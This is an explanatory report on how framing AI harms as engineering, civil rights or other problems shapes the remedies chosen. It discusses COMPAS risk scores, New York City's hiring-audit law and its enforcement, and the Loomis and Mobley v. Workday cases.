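# How framing AI harms as engineering, rights or crime problems shapes the remedies chosen

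## What is a problem frame, and how could it choose a remedy?

Framing means describing a situation in a way that draws attention to some of its features and away from others. Scholars of politics, law and journalism have studied it for about fifty years, largely to understand why governments respond so differently to harms that look alike. The idea applies readily to artificial intelligence (AI) because the people who build AI systems and the people harmed by them seldom agree on what kind of harm it is. If a program that sorts job applications rejects older people, an engineer may see a badly trained model where a lawyer sees discrimination. Similar disputes surround sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos, usually made with AI), suicides among chatbot users, and the fear that a very capable system could cause a catastrophe.

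Here, a frame is a description of a problem that covers what went wrong, who caused it and what should be done. A remedy is anything people do in response to the harm, such as a technical fix, a payment, a takedown, a punishment, a new duty or a new public body. The choice of frame plausibly influences the choice of remedy, but explaining how takes some care.

### How a frame works

Most researchers start from a definition by the communication scholar Robert Entman. Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing* that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them ...", meaning easier to notice, understand and remember. This promotes some mix of four things: a definition of the problem, a diagnosis of its cause, a moral judgement and a recommended treatment. His example was American foreign news during the cold war, which treated civil wars abroad as problems, blamed them on communist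 rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and recommended US support for the other side. Readers who had accepted the diagnosis and the judgement needed little persuading to accept the treatment.

Not every text contains all four parts. For example, a company statement that blames "biased data" for a bad result gives a cause but doesn't mention the people who chose the data, so readers have to work out for themselves whether anyone is owed anything.

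Entman cited an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 and to choose between two programmes. When the programmes were described in terms of lives saved, 72 percent preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same programmes were described in terms of deaths, only 22 percent chose the certain option, in which 400 people would die. Entman also cited a survey finding about AIDS, which is closer to real policy. Most respondents supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question emphasized civil liberties, and most supported mandatory testing when it emphasized public health.

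What a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American political leaders argued over whether to fight soon or give sanctions more time. Hardly anyone in the news discussed negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so it won few supporters, and politicians felt no pressure to discuss it. This is why Entman called the frame in a news text "the imprint of power". He also thought frames had limits. Readers bring their own settled ideas to a text, and finding a frame in a newspaper does not prove that it changed anyone's mind.

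### Who owns a problem, and who must answer for it

In the opening chapter of *The Culture of Public Problems*, a 1981 book about drinking and driving in the United States, the sociologist Joseph Gusfield distinguishes ownership of a public problem from responsibility for it. Ownership is the power to define the problem and say what should be done about it. Responsibility can be causal or political. Causal responsibility concerns what produces the harm, which is a matter of fact or of belief about fact. Political responsibility is the obligation to do something about it. The two can easily differ. Rain causes a flood, but voters expect the government to deal with it.

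Safety organisations, police and researchers did most to define drink-driving as a problem. They gave causal responsibility to the drinker at the wheel, and political responsibility mostly to the police and the courts. *Making visible the politics and ethics of alcohol policy research*, a later review of Gusfield's argument, describes the result as a "drama of individualism" with the "killer drunk" at its centre. In this account, the motorist's moral failings explain the crash, and social institutions and physical surroundings play no part. A bar that customers can reach only by car is also part of the cause, but few people would think of treating the planning decision as a crime.

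Gusfield argued that alcohol was one of several real causes of crashes, and that treating it as the cause that counted was a political and ethical choice. Barry Schwartz's review of the book, as quoted by the bookseller SlugBooks, points out that Gusfield did not deny alcohol's role in crashes or the need to act on it.

### Four causal stories

The political scientist Deborah Stone offers a useful tool for sorting such choices in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989). She defines a causal story as an account that turns a problem from bad luck into someone's doing. *Individual Interpretation Matters* (Adams, 2012) presents Stone's scheme as a grid based on whether anyone guided the action on purpose and whether anyone intended the consequences. The grid gives four kinds of story: accidental, mechanical, inadvertent and intentional.

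In an invented case, a pharmacy chain buys a program that scores job applications and invites the top fifth to interview. After a year, someone finds that applicants over 50 get interviews at a third of the rate of younger applicants.

In the accidental story, the chain happened to advertise in a year when few older pharmacists were looking for work, and those who applied happened to lack a new certificate. Nobody is to blame, and the company is obliged, at most, to check next year's figures.

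In the mechanical story, the program does what its makers set it up to do. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter, quotes Stone's definition of mechanical causes as things without a will of their own that humans "designed, programmed, or trained" to produce certain consequences. For example, the vendor might have set the program to give extra points for a degree from the last ten years. Stone's category also covers people who carry out the will of others automatically, which fits the recruiters who never opened a low-scoring file. The obvious remedy is to change the setting and make the recruiters read those files.

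In the inadvertent story, the vendor meant well but was careless. Its staff wanted to find people who would stay in the job, so they trained the program on the chain's past hires, who were mostly young. The program learned to favor traits that young applicants share. The remedies that come to mind are testing before sale, better data, and perhaps compensation from the vendor for failing to check.

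In the intentional story, a regional manager bought this program to get a younger, cheaper workforce. Punishment seems appropriate because the story now has a villain.

The rejection letters are identical in all four versions. Evidence could decide between them, but only if somebody looks for it, and a person who believes the accidental version has no reason to search the manager's email. People can also switch from one version to another after the event. The same textbook chapter recounts how human error led the state of Hawaii to send out a false missile alert in 2018, and how officials then blamed the slow correction on a flaw in the alert system.

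These stories also differ in political force. Adams gave 778 college students one of several short texts about a land-use dispute in Montana. Texts describing intentional harm strongly shifted opinion, while those describing inadvertent harm moved only readers who had begun on the opposite side. The study measured opinion immediately after reading, so it does not show whether the stories would affect legislation. A newer experiment, in *Participatory Research to Build Narrative Power*, found that a story about unaffordable health care reduced how much readers blamed patients. But changes in policy do not always match changes in whom the news blames. Conis and Hoenicke (2021), in *Measles, Media and Memory*, studied five decades of measles coverage in two California newspapers and found that blame shifted from nature to government to individual parents, even as policy expanded the government's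 role in providing and requiring vaccines.

### Five frames for AI harm

Arguments about AI mostly draw on five frames. The engineering frame treats a harm as a defect or hazard in a system, for its builders to measure and reduce. The rights frame treats it as a wrong to a person or group entitled to notice, challenge and redress. The crime frame treats it as an offence by someone with a guilty state of mind, which the state investigates and punishes. The product-liability frame treats it as the result of a defective product or a missing warning, for which the maker must pay. The security frame treats it as a threat to the nation, for defence, intelligence and export authorities to handle.

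| Frame | What went wrong | Who is responsible | What must be proved | Usual remedy | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | A defect or hazard in a system | The people who build and operate it | A measurable failure on some test | Retraining, filters, monitoring, technical standards | The company's own staff, sometimes with a standards body |
| Rights | A wrong to a person or group | The organisation that made or used the decision | Unequal treatment, a missing notice or hearing, or under some laws an unequal effect | Notice, appeal, correction, damages | Courts and rights agencies, usually after a complaint |
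| Crime | An offence | An individual offender, less often a company | The act and a guilty state of mind, beyond reasonable doubt | Prison, fines | Police, prosecutors and criminal courts |
| Product liability | A defective product or a missing warning | The maker or seller | The defect, and its causal link to the injury | Damages, often with a redesign afterwards | Civil courts, through the injured person's lawyers |
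| Security | A threat to the nation | A hostile state or group, or a company with dangerous technology | Officials' judgement that the threat is credible, sometimes on secret evidence | Export controls, restricted access, government testing | Defence, intelligence and export authorities |

The column on proof probably has the most influence on what happens next. An engineer at the pharmacy chain's vendor needs only the interview rates to start work, and could have a fairer program running within weeks. That would help everyone who applies afterwards, but not the people the program has already turned away, who may never learn that a program was involved.

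The rights frame starts from the people affected. Some discrimination laws accept proof of disparate impact, meaning a practice's unequal effect on groups, without proof of intent. Under these laws, an applicant can win even if the discrimination was inadvertent, without having to find evidence of intent such as a manager's email. But the applicant must first know there is something to complain about, and then have the time and money to pursue it.

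The crime frame depends on a story of intentional harm, or something close to it. Prosecutors can pursue a man who makes a fake sexual image of a classmate far more easily than a vendor that failed to check its data. Product liability does not require intent, but courts apply it mainly to physical injury and property damage, and a lost interview is neither. The security frame hardly fits the pharmacy case unless the vendor answers to a hostile government and holds the files of a million workers.

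A frame can therefore affect the remedy through ordinary steps. A description of the harm directs attention to certain facts, those facts point to a responsible party, and that party falls under an institution with its own rules of proof and only a few tools. Public opinion also plays a part. *One Health in the public mind*, a study of how people explain diseases that spread from animals, holds that problem definitions shape which solutions seem legitimate or feasible. The available remedy may also shape the frame, since a prosecutor with a suitable statute has a reason to call something a crime.

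Several frames can also apply to one harm at once. For example, a company can repair a program while applicants rejected by its customers sue.

### Car safety before and after 1966

American car safety is a well-known case of a country changing how it described a harm. Until the early 1960s, car makers and safety organisations mostly blamed crashes on drivers' mistakes, and a popular joke blamed "the nut behind the wheel". The remedies therefore targeted drivers, through education, licensing, traffic policing and slogans.

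Researchers such as Hugh DeHaven at Cornell University had meanwhile found that much of the injury in a car crash comes from a second collision, when the body hits the steering column, the dashboard or the road outside. Injuries could therefore be treated as a design problem. Drivers will always make mistakes, but a manufacturer can build a steering column that collapses instead of piercing the driver's chest. In November 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader brought this argument to the public in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused the industry of selling cars it knew to be dangerous. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and in March 1966 its president had to apologise before a Senate subcommittee. The argument for safer design was now tied to an intentional story, in which a corporation knowingly did harm.

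President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act that September. It gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new cars and required manufacturers to notify owners of defects. In Gusfield's terms, a large share of political responsibility passed from drivers to manufacturers, and a new federal agency took over much of the ownership of the problem. But the older frame survived. On the same day, Johnson signed the Highway Safety Act, which paid for state programmes on drivers and roads.

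People often cite the fall in the US road death rate as proof that regulating the vehicle worked. By federal figures, 5.5 people died for every 100 million vehicle miles in 1966. The rate was about 3.4 in 1980, 1.5 in 2000 and 1.26 in 2023, a fall of more than three quarters since 1966.

The rate had already fallen from about 24 in 1921 to about 5 in 1960, before the federal government set any general standards for cars. It fell by an average of about 4 percent a year over that period, compared with about 2.5 percent a year between 1966 and 2023. Early gains may have come more easily, as towns paved their roads and put up traffic lights, and the rate had been rising for several years before the 1966 Act. But the long decline clearly had causes other than federal standards, including divided highways, faster emergency care and tougher drink-driving laws after 1966.

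A better estimate comes from comparing the crash outcomes of vehicles with and without particular features. The federal road safety agency used this method to calculate in 2015 that vehicle safety technologies had saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. But in the early 1980s only about one American in seven wore a belt. Use climbed to around nine in ten after states began to fine people for not wearing them, starting with New York in 1984. The most successful device of the vehicle frame therefore owed much of its success to a remedy from the driver frame. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers in safer cars take more risks and cancel out the benefit. Later studies mostly found that such behaviour offsets only part of it.

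The change of frame in 1966 brought about a new kind of remedy, which saved many lives but does not account for the whole fall in the death rate. The change also did not settle the argument over blame. Drunk drivers returned to the centre of public attention in the early 1980s, when bereaved parents campaigned for harsher penalties.

### Remedies that last and remedies for show

The federal car safety agency still sets standards and oversees recalls sixty years later. It is a durable institution, meaning a remedy that has legal force, staff and money, that people use, and that outlives its founders. A performative fix is a remedy that signals action but changes little for those harmed or those responsible. Whether a remedy is durable or performative depends heavily on its legal form.

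A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and it stays in force until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down. An executive order is an instruction from a president or governor to the agencies under them, and the next holder of the office can cancel it with a signature. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a related kind of executive rule. A 2024 White House memorandum required federal agencies to tell people about certain uses of AI and let them opt out, but its April 2025 replacement dropped both requirements. Statutes usually last longer, but legislatures can replace them too, as Colorado did with its AI Act in May 2026.

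A private right of action lets a harmed person sue without waiting for a regulator. Colorado's new law entitles consumers to notice, correction and human review, but it has no private right of action, so only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Supporters of private suits argue that a regulator can pursue only a few cases a year. Opponents reply that lawsuits are an expensive way to make policy and can push companies to settle weak claims.

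Section 230, a 1996 US law, shields online services from liability for content supplied by others. It has protected websites from many lawsuits over users' posts, but it fits chatbots less well because the company's own model generates the text.

Officials can produce a performative fix in good faith. They may set up inventories and councils, run short of staff, and come to treat the published inventory as the protection itself. Gaikwad and colleagues call this risk "legitimacy before protection", but say they have not shown it happening. Gusfield's *The culture of public problems* describes something similar in the handling of drunk drivers, where the public ceremony of the law does not always match the routine work of the people who apply it.

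## What followed from treating algorithmic bias as an engineering problem?

Algorithmic bias is the tendency of a computer system to produce worse results for some groups of people than for others. People who see it as an engineering problem treat it as a defect, so they usually measure the gap between groups and have the system's builders close it. Computer scientists had been studying such gaps for years when a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, brought the subject to public attention. The dispute also revealed a difficulty that better engineering cannot remove.

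### The COMPAS dispute

Courts in many parts of the United States have used COMPAS scores, which run from 1 to 10, to help decide matters such as whether to release someone before trial. The tool's maker, Northpointe, based the scores on 137 questions, none of them about race, that defendants answered or officials filled in from criminal records. According to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*, the formula included education and employment, but the company declined to share its calculations, which it called proprietary.

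In May 2016 reporters at ProPublica, an American news organisation, published *Machine Bias*, which tested how COMPAS scores had performed in Broward County, Florida. They took the scores of people arrested there in 2013 and 2014 and checked which of them the police arrested again within two years. Downey's *Predicting Crime* analyses the 7,214 defendants in ProPublica's public data. COMPAS made mistakes about Black and white defendants at roughly the same overall rate, but the mistakes were of different kinds. In the table below, "higher risk" means a score of 5 or more.

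| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not arrested again | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Rated lower risk, among those arrested again | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Arrested again, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on the second and third rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher-risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to have received low scores.

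Northpointe's case rested on the last row. A judge looking at a high score wants to know how likely the person is to reoffend, and that likelihood was about the same for both groups. Three criminal justice researchers, Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp, also defended the tool, arguing in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that ProPublica had relied on faulty statistics and had not shown COMPAS to be racially biased.

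### Why both sides could be right

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained the disagreement in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) with an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of a group who go on to reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who do reoffend.
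- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the tool flags anyway.

To illustrate the formula, suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, half the people reoffend, and the tool flags 300 of those 500. Since only 60 percent of its flags are right, it also wrongly flags 200 people, or 40 percent of the 500 in group A who do not reoffend.

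In group B the base rate is 40 percent. The tool flags 240 of the 400 reoffenders and wrongly flags 160 of the 600 people who do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is only about 27 percent. The tool is equally reliable in both groups, and the gap in false positive rates comes entirely from the base rates.

Real COMPAS data show the same pattern. With the figures from the table, the formula gives false positive rates of about 44 percent for Black defendants and 23 percent for white defendants, each within a percentage point of the rate ProPublica found. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues proved a closely related result in the same year.

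An engineer could equalise the false positive rates in the example, but every method has a drawback. The tool could flag 600 people in group B instead of 400, but 80 of the extra 200 would be people who would not reoffend. It could keep flagging the same 240 reoffenders in group B and add enough wrong flags to raise the group's false positive rate to 40 percent, but then flagged people would have a 50 percent chance of reoffending in group B and a 60 percent chance in group A. Or it could flag fewer people in group A, but it would then miss 300 reoffenders there instead of 200.

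A more accurate tool would reduce the trade-off. With a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1, the two groups' false positive rates would be 10 percent and about 7 percent. The gap disappears only if the groups have the same base rate or the tool never flags anyone wrongly, and no one has built a tool for human behaviour that never does so.

Someone has to decide which measure matters, and that depends on what happens to the people the tool gets wrong. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) compared two uses. An automated CV screen that wrongly rejects a good candidate ends that person's chances, while one that wrongly passes a weak candidate means an extra interview for the employer. In a criminal court, the worse mistake may be the false positive, which keeps someone locked up. The paper noted that people could disagree with its judgements about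 these cases, but that such judgements could not be made mathematically.

The Broward base rates come from arrests, and police do not find every offence or patrol every neighbourhood equally. Some of the difference between 51 and 39 percent may reflect policing, and a model trained on those arrests would learn it as if it were a difference between the defendants themselves.

Ben Green, a legal and technology scholar, argued in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) that researchers get stuck on the conflict between fairness measures because they study only the inputs and outputs of one decision point. There are more options beyond that point. If a high score led to a reminder about a court date instead of a jail cell, a gap in false positive rates would do far less damage. But the maker of a risk score cannot make that change without a court or legislature.

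### The case for measuring

There is still a strong case for the engineering frame, and the COMPAS dispute supports it. A Black defendant in Broward County who got a high score and then did not reoffend could not have known whether the score was an isolated mistake or part of a pattern. The pattern became visible only when somebody counted thousands of cases. A job applicant who gets a rejection email likewise cannot tell whether it is part of a pattern.

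A correction to software can also reach everyone at once. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in the journal *Science* on a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program used predicted medical costs as a measure of illness. American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, so the program ranked Black patients as healthier than they were. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The maker confirmed the fault in its own records of about 3.7 million patients, and a version that predicted illness as well as cost cut the bias by 84 percent. Changing the habits of thousands of doctors and administrators would probably have taken years.

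That repair was possible because the designers had made a mistake they could recognise. Nobody had wanted a program that treated cost as if it were illness. In the COMPAS case, however, the two sides wanted different things from the tool.

### What falls outside the model

Selbst and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, social scientists and a lawyer, objected to the method itself. Computer scientists work by abstraction, describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. The group argued that fairness belongs to whole institutions, such as a court system or a hiring process, and that treating it as a property of the software is an "abstraction error". They described five "traps" that follow from the error.

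The framing trap matters most here. The "frame" is the boundary that engineers draw around the thing they test. Risk scores are recommendations, and judges do not follow them consistently. Suppose a tool recommends detention for 30 of every 100 defendants in both groups, and a judge overrules half of the recommendations for white defendants but only a tenth of those for Black defendants. The court then jails 15 of every 100 white defendants and 27 of every 100 Black defendants, yet the tool still passes a test of equal treatment because it recommended detention at the same rate for both groups.

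Selbst and colleagues made a similar point about reusing software in new settings, since a definition of fairness that suits one court may not suit another, let alone an employer. They also argued that fairness depends partly on procedure and continuing political argument. A formula fixes one answer, and the people who chose it are usually not accountable to those affected.

Some researchers have accepted most of this but kept the measurements. *Fair Enough?* (2023), a review of the limits of fairness requirements, treats statistical measures as aids to thinking about how a disparity arose, not as substitutes for that thinking. In *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2019), Levy, Robinson and colleagues argued that technical work is useful even to people who want much deeper reform, because it can diagnose a problem precisely and show where technical remedies run out. Chouldechova's result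 is a good example of the second use, because it is a mathematical proof that rules out a purely mathematical answer.

The objection is right that a test of the score alone cannot show that the court is fair. It is less convincing as a reason to stop testing, because an analyst could also count final decisions, which would reveal the judge's overrulings in the example. Responsibility is a harder problem. Northpointe could change its scores but not a judge's habits or a county's detention policy, and arguing about whether a score is fair puts little pressure on judges and county officials.

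### New York City's audit law

New York City made this kind of measurement compulsory for employers. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers automated employment decision tools, meaning software that scores, ranks or sorts candidates and substantially assists or replaces a human decision. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that employers may use such a tool only if they ensure it has had a bias audit and give the required notices. After two delays, enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

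An independent auditor must examine the tool every year, and the employer must publish a summary on its website. The main statistic is the impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median instead of the selection rate. The auditor does the calculation for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them.

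Regulators enforcing US discrimination law treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, under a guideline called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 has no such threshold, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, although it might face trouble under other laws. The law also doesn't require audits to cover age. If the pharmacy chain in the earlier example had been in New York, it could have published a clean audit while its program turned away most applicants over 50.

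Auditors must use their own judgement for much of the remaining work. Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the city's rules don't specify how an auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, Lucas Wright and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell University students to look for the published audits as a job seeker might. Each student had up to 30 minutes per employer. They checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool (*Null Compliance*, 2024). Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

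The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool falls under the definition. Two companies can use identical software and reach different answers, depending on how much weight their recruiters say they give the score. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may be ignoring the law. Outsiders cannot tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company had stopped using the tools for New York jobs.

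Employers also have a reason to keep a bad result private. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost much more. A published impact ratio of 0.6 would be useful evidence for anyone suing. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8, which is consistent with employers withholding bad results but does not prove it.

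Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and collected 116 audits from 44 reports. In this larger set, 53 percent had at least one ratio below 0.8. Each audit contains many ratios, so most individual ratios could still be above 0.8. They also found audits with little connection to real hiring. The rules allow auditors to use test data when an employer lacks enough records of its own, and one auditor used randomly generated scores.

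Missing data is a more common weakness. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and auditors leave these people out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues showed that if a group has *a* known applicants, *s* of whom advanced, and *x* other applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*a*+*x*) and (*s*+*x*)/(*a*+*x*). In the example with 100 women, 25 applicants of unknown sex could put the women's selection rate between 0.32 and 0.52, and their impact ratio between 0.64 and 1.04.

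On this calculation, 70 percent of the published ratios could have a true value below 0.8 if every unknown applicant belongs to the group in question, which the authors consider unlikely. If the unknown applicants have the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the share drops to 28 percent. Either way, a reader who sees 0.85 on a company's website cannot be confident that the true ratio is above 0.8.

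### Enforcement and the Comptroller's audit

The city relied mostly on complaints to find violations. By September 2024 it had received none, a spokesperson told Columbia News Service (*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, 2024). In the same article, the journalist Hilke Schellmann said that job seekers do not learn why they were rejected or moved forward. Without that information, they would have little to base a complaint on. The law also gives them no private right of action.

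In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the first two years of enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law and called the enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline were misdirected and never reached the department that enforces the law. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

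The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations. Both reviews covered only companies that had published audits, so they were among the few that had openly accepted that the law applied to them.

*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a blog post by Timko and Schmidt from a consulting firm that sells the bias audits the law requires, describes the city's reply. The department saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and said that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better routing of complaints and more use of the city's own technical experts. But it refused to investigate why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violators without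 a complaint, or to pursue all of the violations that the Comptroller had flagged. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it had this power and rarely used it.

### Who had to answer for the tool

Local Law 144 puts its duties on employers, although most of them rent their hiring software. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) describes hiring systems assembled from several companies' products. One vendor's program may read CVs, another's may rank them, and the employer chooses the cut-off score. Each part can look unbiased on its own and still contribute to discrimination when combined with the others.

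| Party | Duty under Local Law 144 | What it can see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | None | Designs the tool, but sees little of how each employer uses it |
| Employer | Commission and publish an annual audit, notify applicants | Chooses the tool and its settings, but usually cannot inspect the model |
| Auditor | Be independent and calculate the ratios | Often has limited access to the model and its data |
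| City department | Enforce the rules | Can demand answers and seek fines |
| Applicant | None, but enforcement depends on complaints | Sees only the outcome, and sometimes a notice |

Vendors can refuse to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets. The engineers who could repair a biased tool therefore have no duty under the law, which falls instead on employers who cannot repair it. The city chose this arrangement because it can regulate employers in New York but not software companies based elsewhere. The European Union's AI Act gives duties to both the suppliers and the users of hiring tools.

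In 2026, enforcement of the law has gained new leadership and more resources. Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner at the start of the year, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased its budget and staff. A new research and analytics division is meant to help it run data-heavy investigations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to the law firm's clients, lists algorithmic decisions, pricing and subscriptions among the commissioner's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) also reported a city strategy based on enforcing existing laws.

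Some employers can now use AI hiring agents, which may look up information or ask for more evidence before they judge a candidate. *AgentFairBench* (2026) tests such agents on invented profiles with names that suggest different backgrounds. It measures, among other things, whether an agent asks for extra evidence about candidates from some groups more often than others. New York's audits do not examine that step, so an agent could demand more proof from Black applicants than from white ones and still produce an impact ratio of 1.

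## What followed from treating algorithmic bias as a civil rights problem?

Civil rights law starts with the person affected by a decision. In the rights frame, someone judged by a machine should get notice that a machine was involved, the reasons for the result, a chance to challenge it, and redress if it was wrong. The model's average accuracy does not weaken this claim. If a lender's program judges 95 percent of 10,000 applicants correctly, the other 500 are still owed redress.

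There is also a practical argument for civil rights remedies. An applicant often knows something that is missing from the program's data, such as that the unpaid debt on file belongs to a stranger with the same name. Compensation, unlike a repair, can help people the program has already harmed.

But a right is only useful to someone who can invoke it. Gaikwad and colleagues distinguish an organisation's duty from an affected person's right. Rules may require officials to tell people about an AI system but give those people no remedy if the officials never do. Individuals who cannot see the pattern behind their own rejection can sometimes rely on disparate impact, which a group can prove with statistics.

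### A sentence in Wisconsin

In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

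Loomis argued that the scores violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He could not check their accuracy because Northpointe kept the formula secret. The scores described groups of offenders, although he had a right to an individual sentence. The tool also took his sex into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three of Loomis's arguments in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and records that went into his score, that taking sex into account made the tool more accurate, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But the court barred judges from using a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required any sentencing report with COMPAS scores to carry a written warning. The warning covers five points, including the secret formula, the lack of a validation study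 for Wisconsin, and the studies suggesting that the tool rates minority offenders as riskier than they are.

Loomis's sentence stood, and in 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear his case. He had a recognised right, a lawyer and a hearing, but no access to the COMPAS formula. A judge who reads the warning learns that a score of 8 may be too high for some minority defendants, but still can't tell whether it is too high for the defendant being sentenced. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

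### Suing the vendor: *Mobley v. Workday*

Most job applicants have even less evidence to work with. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* describes Derek Mobley as a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

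US employment discrimination laws mainly bind employers, so Mobley needed a theory that would reach a software company. The argument runs as follows:

1. The statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents.
2. Deciding which applicants go forward is a traditional part of an employer's job.
3. Employers who let Workday's software reject or rank applicants have delegated part of that job to Workday.
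4. Workday is therefore their agent and must answer for discrimination in the part it performs.

Workday replied that it only sells tools, and that its customers choose the criteria and make the decisions. In July 2024 the federal judge Rita Lin let the agent theory go ahead, but dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated on purpose. She distinguished Workday's products, as Mobley described them, from a spreadsheet that sorts applicants as an employer instructs. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), she also wanted to avoid a loophole that would let an employer hand its screening to a vendor and leave applicants with nobody to hold responsible. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, had filed a brief supporting Mobley's theory.

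On 16 May 2025 Judge Lin granted preliminary certification of a nationwide collective action on the age claim. People must opt in to a collective action, whereas an ordinary class action includes everyone who does not opt out. Workday objected that its customers use the software differently, and Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* notes that some employers can switch features on or off. The judge answered that the applicants were "alike in the central way that matters" because Workday's ranking system applied to all of them (quoted in Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*, 2025). The potential group is very large, since Workday had told the court that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period covered.

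The standard for preliminary certification is low. Seyfarth, a law firm that represents employers, objected that the judge gave more weight to Mobley's description of the products than to Workday's evidence. Workday can contest the grouping again after both sides have exchanged evidence.

Older applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join the case against Workday. In January Workday had tried to get the age claim dismissed by arguing that the federal age discrimination statute lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. HR Dive reported that two federal appeals courts had read the statute that way, while the California district court had taken the opposite view in 2017. The age claim survived an order of 6 March, which Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* described as changing little.

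In June 2026 the judge went further on the vendor's role, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. She let claims proceed under California law even for applicants and jobs outside the state, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its screening from its California headquarters. She held that an employer's agent can be directly liable under California law for its own discrimination, even if the employer would not be liable under that law. She also let a disability claim proceed on the theory that software can infer illness from gaps in employment, but dismissed a late claim about Asian American applicants and struck allegations about Workday's own hiring.

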